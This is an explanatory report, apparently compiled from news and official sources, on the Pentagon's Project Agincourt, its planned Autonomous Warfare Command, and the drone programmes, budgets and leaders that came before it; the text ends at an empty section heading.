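# Project Agincourt and the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command

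## How the US military separates command from weapons buying

Project Agincourt is a Pentagon team that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026. He gave it about a year to design and prepare a new military headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems, called the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM. A four-star officer would lead the planned command, which is due by 1 October 2027 and did not yet exist in early December 2026.

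Hegseth announced Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that the plan responds to a complaint that the technology is moving faster than the military can buy it. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over budgets, buying, training and personnel that normally belong to armed services such as the Army and Navy. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*, quoted Hegseth as telling the audience, "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale."

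That is a large claim in the US military, because the people who direct forces in war and the people who buy their weapons work in different organisations and answer to different bosses. Congress wrote much of that arrangement into law, and the Pentagon says it will need new legislation for the command.

The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and Hegseth the Secretary of War. An executive order of 5 September 2025 introduced both as "secondary" titles. Many official documents about the project use them, though the older names remain in the statutes.

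### Who equips the forces and who directs them

The United States has five military services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. They are grouped into three military departments, because the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy and the Space Force to the Department of the Air Force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command, the services recruit and train people, draw up budgets, specify what a new weapon must do and manage the programme that buys it.

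Combatant commands, not the military services, run wars. The legal definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Northern Command, is a command with "broad, continuing missions" and forces from at least two military departments. Orders for operations go from the President to the Defense Secretary to the head of the combatant command. Orders for everything that happens before a unit deploys also go through the President and the Defense Secretary, but then to the civilian secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

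For example, the Navy buys a warship and recruits and trains its crew, but when the ship is in the Middle East, Central Command, the combatant command for that region, decides what it does. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command links the two. It is a component command, the part of the Navy that supplies and manages naval forces for Central Command and takes operational orders from it.

Congress set the present form of this division in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Several operations had gone badly in the years before, including the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed confusion over whether the services or the joint commanders were in charge. The Act put the joint commanders in charge of operations and left budgets and buying with the services.

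The imbalance in funding is easiest to see at Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces. Congress provided $593.8 million for the command's operations in fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Air Force and the Navy maintain the existing missiles, submarines and bombers and develop new ones. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of operating, maintaining, modernising and buying nuclear forces at $946 billion over ten years. The two figures cover different things and different periods, so their ratio would be meaningless, but the services clearly control more money than the command. The primer on control and command identified no public way for Congress to directly track what combatant commands spend, because the money typically flows through the military departments to the component commands.

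The combatant commands' needs drive much of what the department sets out to buy, and Congress has given two of them, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, unusual legal powers over equipment. But a commander who wants a new kind of drone must ordinarily persuade a service to budget for it, and that service has its own priorities. If Congress agrees, "service-like authorities" would free AUTOWARCOM from this reliance on the services.

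### Regional, functional and sub-unified commands

The US military has eleven combatant commands today. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Defense Department (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven as regional, including Northern Command, which is responsible for the defence of North America, and Space Command, whose region begins at an altitude of 100 kilometres. The other four are functional commands, each responsible for a type of work instead of a territory. Strategic Command, for example, has the mission of deterring strategic attack, which covers nuclear attack and other attacks with comparably grave effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the command (2026).

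A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters that a combatant commander creates within their own command, with the Defense Secretary's approval, for a narrower mission or area. Its head reports to the combatant commander rather than directly to the Defense Secretary, according to the news site MeriTalk. Such a headquarters can later become a full combatant command. Africa Command spent its first year as a sub-unified command under European Command before becoming independent in October 2008, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

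Hegseth's plans for drones have similarly grown, from the sub-unified command he promised Congress in April 2026 to a full combatant command. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news site's version of the official release, describes the planned command as a four-star functional combatant command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

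"Functional" is a slightly awkward label for AUTOWARCOM. One headquarters can take charge of a job such as moving troops and cargo or deterring a nuclear attack, but drones are a class of equipment that forces all over the world want to use. The release describes the command's purpose as scaling autonomous warfare across the joint force, which is closer to what a service does when it trains and equips units than to what Strategic Command does with its bombers. It is not clear from the title whether the new command would also direct drone units in combat or would mostly prepare them for other commanders.

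Four stars mark the highest grade that any serving US general or admiral holds. The head of every combatant command and the uniformed chief of every service hold this grade. The President appoints these officers and the Senate confirms them. A four-star head of AUTOWARCOM would therefore have the same rank as the chiefs of the Army and Navy, which matters in an argument over money or people, and as the head of a combatant command would report directly to the Defense Secretary. Congress limits the number of generals and admirals by law, so the grade is also a sign of priority.

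Not every command led by a four-star officer is a combatant command. The Army's new Western Hemisphere Command at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, has a four-star commander, but it is a component command, which supplies Army forces to Northern Command and Southern Command.

### From a stated need to a delivered weapon

If officers at Indo-Pacific Command want a drone that can search a stretch of ocean for twelve hours, they describe what they lack. A service, probably the Navy, turns the description into a requirement, a document specifying how far the aircraft must fly, what it must carry and what it must survive. The Navy then puts the programme into its budget request, where it competes with ships and missiles for money. The request goes through the Defense Department and the White House to Congress. An idea that comes too late for one year's request generally waits for the next.

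Once Congress has provided the money, a programme office in the Navy invites bids and signs a contract. The company designs the drone and builds prototypes. Testers fly them, find faults and send them back. When the design passes, the company begins production, the Navy trains crews, and the first units reach initial operational capability, meaning they can do the basic job. The Navy can provide those units to the command that asked for the drone only after they reach this stage.

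Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they take a very long time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). It found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects the average to rise further because several programmes are postponing intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates.

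Buying weapons requires coordinating three separate processes. One sets requirements, another allocates money and a third does the buying. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that the services still have difficulty coordinating them. It cites weak use of feedback from troops as one reason billions of dollars went to equipment that did not consistently meet their needs or arrive when they needed it.

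Under the Pentagon's traditional approach, which GAO calls linear, officials fix a weapon's cost, schedule and performance near the start, and engineers spend years working towards those targets. GAO lists "overly prescriptive requirements" among the persistent causes of delay. If the threat changes in year four, the requirement from year one still stands until somebody reopens it. In testimony from June 2026, GAO also described an incentive to award very large development contracts and commit the funds quickly, so that another programme does not get them. Its examples include thousands of the Army's augmented-vision headsets that are headed for storage.

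Testing usually shows when a weapon's schedule was too optimistic. The Army called off several early flight tests of Dark Eagle, its ground-launched hypersonic missile, because of problems. DefenseScoop reported that the Army and the Navy paused manufacturing until the missile had flown successfully, and that delivery slipped more than two years past the original goal. Faults in the missile caused the delay, and without the tests those faults would have reached soldiers.

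The Pentagon has had a faster route for some years, the middle tier of acquisition, which programmes are meant to complete within five years. Its record suggests that a shorter procedure is not enough. According to GAO's annual assessment, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025, and of the eight programmes still developing such technologies in 2026, seven had technologies that remained immature. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a wider overhaul of acquisition, which the services are still carrying out.

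The 12-year average comes from the most expensive programmes, including nuclear submarines and intercontinental missiles, so it is a poor guide to how long the Army needs to buy a small quadcopter. A stronger argument against the ordinary path is that small drones depend heavily on commercial parts and software, which change quickly. GAO contrasts the 12 years with commercial technology cycles "measured in months". Even a two-year wait for a requirement and a budget line could mean that the first drones are out of date when they are delivered.

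The military already departs from its usual buying process for uncrewed systems in one respect. The Department of War's July 2026 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put a central manager, DRPM UxS, over the services' purchases of them. The services still do the buying, but they follow that manager's direction as far as the law allows. Hegseth chose the same office to lead Project Agincourt.

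### Three kinds of drone under one word

The word "autonomous" in the new command's name covers machines that differ in who decides what to attack.

A person steers most of today's drones over a radio link or a cable, watching through the camera, picking the target and giving the command to strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link the critical weakness of current systems. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most such drones then crash or drift away. Remote control is also labor-intensive. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through video goggles, takes three to six people.

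A drone that navigates by itself needs less of this. Its software can hold a course without satellite positioning or plan a route around an obstacle, but a person still chooses the target. Bondar and Mande write that navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, as is software that recognises likely targets in the camera picture and points them out to the operator.

The third kind of drone selects its own target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which CSIS quotes, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on the human's part in targeting, not on how clever the machine is. A drone that flies itself a thousand kilometres to coordinates an officer typed in therefore does not qualify, while one that a pilot steers to a battlefield and then releases to find and hit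 a tank does, even if it can barely navigate.

It is hard to determine how many weapons of this last kind are in use. Bondar and Mande say that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same analysis, they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "fully autonomous" means something less than doing everything by itself.

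Software outside the drone can also take over decisions. Armies use programs that combine reports from many sensors, show commanders where everything is and assign tasks to drones. If such a program one day picks the targets as well, a drone with no autonomy of its own could carry out an attack that no human chose.

Official descriptions mostly leave out these differences. When Southern Command, the combatant command for Central and South America and the Caribbean, launched its own "Autonomous Warfare Command" in April 2026, it said the unit would use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms and systems", MeriTalk reported. That covers all three kinds of drone, including those a person steers from start to finish. A large Pentagon order for "autonomous" systems may therefore consist mainly of aircraft that pilots fly remotely.

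## The drone programmes and money that came before

Project Agincourt follows three years of attempts to get cheap drones to American units in large numbers. The earliest was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She wanted equipment that was "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, gave the target as "multiple thousands" of expendable, AI-enabled vehicles by 2026. The Pentagon gave itself 24 months, until August 2025.

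The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that deals with commercial technology companies, helped with Replicator. In a statement to the House Armed Services Committee, DIU (2025) credited the initiative with "enormous strides to field multiple thousands of unmanned systems". This wording describes progress and suggests that the Pentagon had not met its target. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* blames late deliveries on unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks. However, it is weak evidence because it also gives Replicator a goal of hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, which appears to be the goal of a later programme.

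Even if the Pentagon had met Replicator's two-year target, the number would have been small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. According to DIU, Ukraine produced roughly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day, so the target amounted to perhaps a day or two of Ukrainian output. The comparison is a little unfair, since Replicator included sea vehicles as well as aircraft and most of Ukraine's drones are small. But the difference in scale still explains why later programmes involve hundreds of thousands of drones.

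A second phase, Replicator 2, aimed instead to stop other people's small drones. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, made the first purchase, a system called DroneHunter, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase*.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The second Trump administration set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in 2025. It grew out of Replicator, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, and the Pentagon placed it in Special Operations Command because that command can move quickly, work across the services and use flexible buying powers.

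DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, described its work to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 5 March 2026. Its job is to match what commanders need with what engineers can design and factories can make. In his written statement, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), he explained that engineers work beside the troops who will use a system, test it until they find its limits, then choose the versions that work best and train people on them.

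Marks's main example was Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that has its own money, buys its equipment centrally, trains its own operators and invents its own tactics, all outside the army's normal doctrine. Open-source reports from Ukraine describe the Russians using drones to hunt artillery and supply hubs behind the front line. Marks concluded that the advantage comes from both the technology and how a force organises itself around it. His argument is close to the case for AUTOWARCOM, and he made it almost seven months before Hegseth announced the command.

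There is less evidence that DAWG itself has succeeded. Marks told the senators, "This model works," and said DAWG had shortened development times, but his written statement contains no count of systems delivered and no before-and-after comparison. It is also unclear how much of Rubicon's success comes from its organisation and how much from its funding, which Marks called significant.

DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reported that Jules Hurst, the official acting as the Pentagon's comptroller, called DAWG "a pathfinder" at a budget briefing in April 2026. Hurst expected the services to carry out many of the programmes, so much of the money in DAWG's budget request could end up with them.

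### Drone Dominance

At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode, and on small uncrewed boats. He said a separate programme, Drone Dominance, would buy first-person-view drones in Group 1, the Pentagon's smallest class, for drones weighing less than 20 pounds (about 9 kilograms).

Drone Dominance goes back to a June 2025 executive order and a memo Hegseth issued the following month. Its money came from that year's reconciliation law, passed under a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority, outside the annual defence budget. The law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, including just over $1 billion for Group 1, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American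 Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

Under the programme, the Pentagon buys drones in four rounds, called "gauntlets". Companies bring their drones to a military base, soldiers fly and score them, and the Pentagon places orders with the winners. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025), the plan for the first round was to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each from 12 companies, for a total of $150 million.

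The first gauntlet, at Fort Benning, Georgia, ended on 1 March 2026. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told the senators four days later that 25 companies had received invitations and that the winners would deliver the 30,000 drones over the next five months. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests. The Pentagon announced the winners of the second round in September and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

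The first two rounds add up to about 90,000 drones, so the last two would have to supply around 210,000 for the programme to reach 300,000. After the first round, $950 million of the $1.1 billion that Metz described would remain for the other 270,000 drones, so the average price would have to fall to about $3,500, 30% below the opening price. On Metz's schedule, the fourth gauntlet would take place around August 2027, so its drones would arrive at about the time AUTOWARCOM is due to open.

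American factories may not be able to do this. Wicker said that Chinese companies hold more than 90% of the world market for non-military small drones, and that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that China also dominates the supply of motors and batteries. He asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or "creating demand that will outstrip supply". He also asked how the services would eventually take over the programme, a question that the plan for a new command has since complicated.

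### Weapons for the war with Iran

During Drone Dominance's first competition, the United States went to war with Iran in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. American forces fired one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. Wicker described the drone, LUCAS, as a reverse-engineered copy of Iran's Shahed 136. In December 2025, Central Command had announced the deployment of Task Force Scorpion Strike, a squadron equipped with LUCAS.

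The fullest public count of what went to the region comes from a Pentagon release of 4 November 2026, which appeared as Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). It lists the following deliveries to Central Command during the year, at a cost of about $782 million:

- more than 1,300 one-way attack drones
- more than 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels
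- more than 24,000 counter-drone systems

More than nine in ten of these items are for defence. The headline figure of 25,000 "autonomous and C-UAS" (counter-drone) systems therefore mostly counts equipment meant to protect American forces from Iranian drones. There are far fewer attack drones than the 30,000 in Drone Dominance's first order, although a LUCAS is much larger than a first-person-view drone and flies much further.

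The release credits all of this to DRPM UxS, the office that now leads Project Agincourt. But Hegseth created that office only on 29 June 2026, and the total covers the whole year. Other organisations must have started some of this work and may have finished a good part of it. The release also does not name Epic Fury, so some of the equipment may have gone to Central Command for other purposes.

According to the same release, the new systems tip the cost exchange, meaning what one side spends to attack compared with what the other spends to stop it, "firmly in favor of the United States", but it gives no unit prices to support this. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers in April that early in the war the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors, small drones that hunt other drones, for roughly $15,000 each, DefenseScoop reported. That comes to about $195 million. JIATF-401 later awarded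 their maker, Perennial Autonomy, a $500 million contract for Merops and two other types of drone, all three already in use by forces under Central Command, according to the Department of War.

### Two commands for autonomous warfare in one week

In late April 2026, two senior figures announced autonomous warfare commands within days of each other. Project Agincourt is now preparing a command separate from both.

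The first was the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command. General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, ordered its creation to help fight drug cartels and respond to large natural disasters in Latin America and the Caribbean. Donovan also recommended the region as a testing ground in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), citing its varied terrain and partner countries eager to try new technology. DAWG and the services were to help work out what people and equipment the new command needed.

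On 29 April, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee, "We will shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare." DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether Hegseth meant Donovan's new organisation. An official referred the reporter back to Hegseth's testimony.

The law firm's blog thought it more likely that Hegseth intended something larger, probably inside Special Operations Command, where DAWG already was. DAWG would then develop the technology and the sub-unified command would deploy it. Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out the military's most sensitive raids, has a similar place within Special Operations Command. The Cipher Brief, however, cited internal documents that already showed an intention to turn DAWG into a full combatant command. DefenseScoop has described a proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command with limited buying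 powers.

By 30 September the sub-unified command had given way to the plan for a four-star combatant command.

### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026, shortly before Hegseth's testimony, the Pentagon unveiled its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 242 times the previous year's $225.9 million and more than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps.

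The ratio may overstate the increase. In March, Wicker said Congress had already provided "significant funding" for DAWG through the 2025 reconciliation law. If the $225.9 million excludes that money, DAWG had more to spend in 2026 than the comparison implies, though the increase would still be enormous.

A second total, about $74 billion, often appears beside the first and already includes it, so the two should not be added together. It covers all the drone and counter-drone funding in the Pentagon's request. The difference, a little over $19 billion, would pay for drones and defences against them in parts of the department outside DAWG.

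The name "Drone Dominance" is also confusing in the budget documents, where DefenseScoop found $39.2 billion under it for buying autonomous systems and expanding American production over several years. That is about 36 times the $1.1 billion that Metz's programme had committed, and it covers far more than small quadcopters.

DAWG's $54.6 billion is 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion defence request, not 15% as some accounts say. The mistake probably comes from confusing the whole request with the part that the administration wanted Congress to pass through a reconciliation bill. The Cipher Brief puts DAWG's money at nearly 15% of "the total reconciliation", which implies that this part is about $365 billion. That percentage also treats all of DAWG's money as reconciliation money, and the sources disagree about whether it is.

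The $39.2 billion is mandatory funding, which the administration wanted from the reconciliation bill. On DefenseScoop's figures, about 72% of DAWG's request depended on the bill, and some $15 billion could have come through the ordinary annual budget. On that split, DAWG could lose the reconciliation money and still have a budget almost 70 times that of 2026. Inside Government Contracts, however, wrote that "nearly all" of the new money depended on the bill. If so, DAWG would keep very little of the increase without it.

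Congress had already used reconciliation to pay for drones in 2025, so doing it again was plausible. But in spring 2026 the blog called the new bill's political prospects uncertain. The Cipher Brief reported that Wicker and Mike Rogers, who lead the Senate and House armed services committees, had warned against restructuring on this scale without a clear strategy. The $54.6 billion was a request, so neither DAWG nor Project Agincourt could count on receiving it.

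### One manager for most of the drones

By mid-2026, the Pentagon's DAWG, Drone Dominance and JIATF-401 were all buying drones or defences against them, alongside the services' own programmes. Hegseth responded by signing a memo on 29 June that created the office of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM UxS). The news became public in July.

Under this model, one person takes charge of a whole family of weapons and reports to the top of the Pentagon, bypassing several layers of officials. Breaking Defense (2026) traced the model to July 2025, when General Michael Guetlein took charge of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States. The Pentagon then appointed similar managers for submarines and for a group of Air Force programmes that includes the B-21 bomber.

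According to the Department of War memo, the office's holdings include:

- aerial drones in Groups 1 to 3, the smaller classes
- uncrewed boats, submarines and ground vehicles
- software for autonomy and for controlling swarms
- counter-drone systems
- the online marketplaces through which units order drones

The office's authority has large exceptions. It does not cover existing major defence acquisition programmes, the legal category for the most expensive projects, or the Navy's current medium-sized uncrewed ship. The office must share decisions about underwater vessels with the submarine manager. Aerial drones above Group 3 are not on the list.

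The memo put DAWG and JIATF-401 under the office immediately. Their directors now also answer to the head of the office, which directs both organisations' missions and funding lines. If Congress grants the billions requested for DAWG, the leader of Project Agincourt would therefore have a strong say in how the Pentagon spends them. The staff of both stayed in their home organisations.

Hegseth's June memo did not name a head for the office. In July, a spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether it had even an interim director, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. The first publicly named head appears to be Owen West, whom Hegseth appointed on 30 September. West had been the senior adviser for Drone Dominance and then the director of DIU. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of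 absence’*, reported that West would answer directly to Hegseth. Under the memo, the head was to report to the deputy secretary, so the job had moved up a level before West started it.

Strictly speaking, the older programmes belong to DRPM UxS, not the project team. But DRPM UxS also leads Project Agincourt, so the table below includes everything under that office as part of the project.

| Programme or body | Position | Reason |
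|---|---|---|
| Replicator 1 | Inside, through DAWG | DAWG grew out of it |
| Replicator 2 | Inside, through JIATF-401 | The task force makes the purchases |
| DAWG | Inside | The June memo names it |
| Drone Dominance | Unclear, probably inside | The memo covers its class of drone but does not name the programme |
| Southern Command's Autonomous Warfare Command | Apart | It belongs to a regional commander, and the office has no authority over operations |
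| Planned sub-unified command | Overtaken | Hegseth now plans a full combatant command |
| DIU | Apart | Its director reports to Hegseth, though it handles contacts with industry for DRPM UxS |

It is less clear who controls Drone Dominance. Its drones are in Group 1, which the memo assigns to the office, and West helped create the programme. But Metz became acting director of DIU in October, and DIU remains a separate organisation. The simplest reading is that DRPM UxS has authority over the purchases, whoever runs the competitions from day to day.

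The Navy has meanwhile added an office with a confusingly similar name. In August 2026 it appointed a Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Robotic and Autonomous Systems to bring together its work on drones. The Department of the Navy (2026) said the new manager would operate "in concert with" the Pentagon's manager. The Navy office is separate from Project Agincourt, but both cover uncrewed boats, so they will have to agree on who makes decisions about those boats.

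The June memo requires the head of DRPM UxS, within 90 days of appointment, to identify every existing programme that falls under the office, with its cost, schedule and staff. Counting from West's appointment, that list is due at the end of December 2026.

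## What Project Agincourt is, who runs it and its deadlines

West's inventory of drone programmes is a small part of the job. Vincent reported that Hegseth, in a memo of 30 September 2026, also told West to test a new way of buying drones and to help set up AUTOWARCOM. This extra work is called Project Agincourt. It does not seem to be a separate organisation from DRPM UxS, because the same two people head both.

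### The announcement at Quantico

Hegseth called the speech a "State of the Force" address. The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026) put the audience in the hundreds. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* listed their grades as E-6 and O-3, which are staff sergeants and captains in the Army. People of those ranks lead the kind of small units that would fly many of the drones.

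AUTOWARCOM was one of six initiatives in the official release. The others included cadet programmes at five universities, a new base covering hundreds of thousands of acres and an Office of Religious Affairs.

Project Meridian, also on the list, is easy to confuse with Project Agincourt. It is a study of future warfare directed by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, who have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to finish it. Luckey co-founded the weapons company Anduril and was a guest at the speech. Turse (2026) objected in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Meridian lets defence contractors plan the military's future. None of Meridian's three directors has an announced role in Project Agincourt.

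Hegseth used the same speech to announce a 20% cut in the number of generals and admirals, according to KOAA News 5's *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026). AUTOWARCOM would therefore gain a four-star post, and presumably some lower-ranking generals, while the services lose some of theirs, so they are unlikely to welcome the new command.

Hegseth argued for the command by saying that the military needs both "bolts of lightning", meaning its existing high-end weapons, and "steady wind and rain", meaning large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose. On this view, the drones would add to expensive missiles and aircraft without replacing them. In the passages that Turse quoted, Hegseth did not say how much money should move between the two.

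The official release called AUTOWARCOM the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history. Nobody can check that yet because the command does not exist. "Peacetime" is also an odd word, because the same release mentioned deliveries of robotic systems for Operation Epic Fury, and The Straits Times described the conflict with Iran as still under way.

The Pentagon published Hegseth's memo, *Project Agincourt: Pathway to the Autonomous Warfare Command*, after the speech. It is presumably the 30 September memo that Vincent (2026) quotes in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*. In the memo, Hegseth asked for a repeatable buying system whose output is "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in ...".

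The ability to adapt is harder to measure than the number of drones in a warehouse, because it shows only when an enemy changes tactics. In an October open letter, the project's leaders proposed to judge success by how quickly problems in the field get a working solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Turse complained that the Pentagon had released few details beyond short descriptions and Hegseth's memos. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially", though Turse's article gives no cost estimate. Another expected institutional inertia to slow the plans, even after Hegseth's repeated dismissals of senior officers. This second prediction fits the experience of the earlier drone programmes better than the first.

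### The two people in charge

Owen West is the project's chief executive officer and Max Strasiser its chief operating officer. These titles come from business and carry no military rank. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth gave West responsibility for "strategic risk, resources, and scale" and Strasiser for "operational problem-solving and the realities of employment in combat". This probably means that West deals with money, factories and Congress, while Strasiser works on whether the equipment is useful to the people who fight with it.

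West is a Marine Corps veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs. During Trump's first term he was assistant secretary of defense for special operations. In the second he worked inside the Pentagon for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, before moving on to drones and DIU. As DIU's director, he reduced its seven technology portfolios to three before Hegseth gave him a second Pentagon office. The three are drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", networks that connect many sensors to many weapons.

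Strasiser is a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. He led the development of uncrewed boats, aircraft and containerised systems at the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six. He was also the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, which teaches people to find out what an aircraft can safely do. He has more direct experience of making such equipment work than the project's other leader.

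He is a senior chief, the second-highest enlisted grade, so even the newest ensign in the Navy outranks him, yet he has co-signed a memo to the four-star heads of the combatant commands. He can do this because both of the project's leaders report directly to Hegseth. This arrangement gives a small team extra influence, but it also makes the project depend heavily on one politician, since a new defence secretary could disband the team even while keeping the drones.

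Neither West nor Strasiser can lead the command they are preparing, because its commander must be a four-star general or admiral. West is a civilian and Strasiser is not a commissioned officer. They will have to hand the project's work to somebody who did not design it and may want to change it.

West is officially on a "leave of absence" from DIU, so he could return. The acting director, West's former deputy Travis Metz, spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, founded an AI consulting firm and, like West, worked on DOGE at the Pentagon. Both men's careers prepared them reasonably well to deal with start-ups and investors, but neither had run a military headquarters like the one the project has to design.

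Bonnie Evangelista, a federal contracting specialist, leads procurement for DRPM UxS, according to Vincent's sources. She helped found the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where the Pentagon shops for commercial AI and data products. Her LinkedIn profile lists "challenging legacy buying models" among her duties. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately tell Vincent which posts on the team were filled, so it is hard to judge whether the team has enough people for the work.

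On 14 October, Hegseth and West discussed the project on a panel with the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force at the annual convention of the Association of the United States Army. The secretaries' appearance shows that they were willing to be publicly associated with the project, but it is weak evidence that their services will give up money or people for it.

### The memo of 30 November

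Exactly two months after the speech, West and Strasiser sent a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and defence agency directors. Vincent (2026) reported its contents in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Date | Step | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Approval of the command's mission | Done, according to West and Strasiser |
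| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the joint force, and direction to the services on careers in robotics | Deadline passed, outcome unclear |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about buying powers and service-like authorities | Still ahead |
| 7 January 2027 | Choice of a commander | Still ahead |
| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability | Still ahead |

AUTOWARCOM's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It is also to "operationalize adaptation", deliver "persistent combat power" and win the cost exchange.

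Most of this mission describes the work of a military service, and only the phrase about combat power hints at directing drones in battle. This makes it a little more likely that AUTOWARCOM would mostly prepare drone units for other commanders, but "deliver" could mean either handing over trained units or sending them to fight.

The mission statement sets no figure or method for judging whether the project is winning the cost exchange, although this is the only part of the mission that sounds measurable. The result depends on which costs are counted. Destroying a much more expensive drone with a $15,000 interceptor is less of a bargain if the crew fires three interceptors, or if the price includes the radar that found the target.

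The 4 December deadline gave the team four days from the date of the memo, so drafts of the guidance probably existed already. Vincent's article came out two days before that deadline. Both items are internal papers, so the team could have sent them on time without any public announcement. Hegseth said in his September speech that the department was phasing in new job frameworks "today", but the services were still waiting for direction on them at the end of November.

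The talks with Congress should be the easiest deadline to meet, since a few briefings would count. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Members who hear the proposals in late December may like them and still have to start again with a new bill. The memo's fallback is that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice for the first permanent commander by 7 January, 99 days after Hegseth said in September that "we will soon have a four-star commander". Trump would still have to formally nominate the candidate, and the Senate would have to vote, before the commander could take charge. If the Senate took three months, the commander would start in April with about half a year left.

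The command is due to open on the first day of fiscal year 2028, and the Pentagon usually sends Congress its budget request for the coming fiscal year in the first months of the calendar year. Project Agincourt therefore has to estimate the command's cost before its commander can have much say in it. If the team misses the deadline for that request, AUTOWARCOM could open with money borrowed from other parts of the department.

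Vincent reported no milestone between 7 January and 1 October. The memo covers only near-term dates, so the Pentagon may have a fuller schedule. The hardest work must happen in those almost nine months: confirming a commander, finding a headquarters, moving staff and agreeing with the services on who controls what. In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for CSIS, Cancian (2026) concluded that all of Hegseth's latest initiatives "face a long process", including those with support from both parties.

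### Has the target changed?

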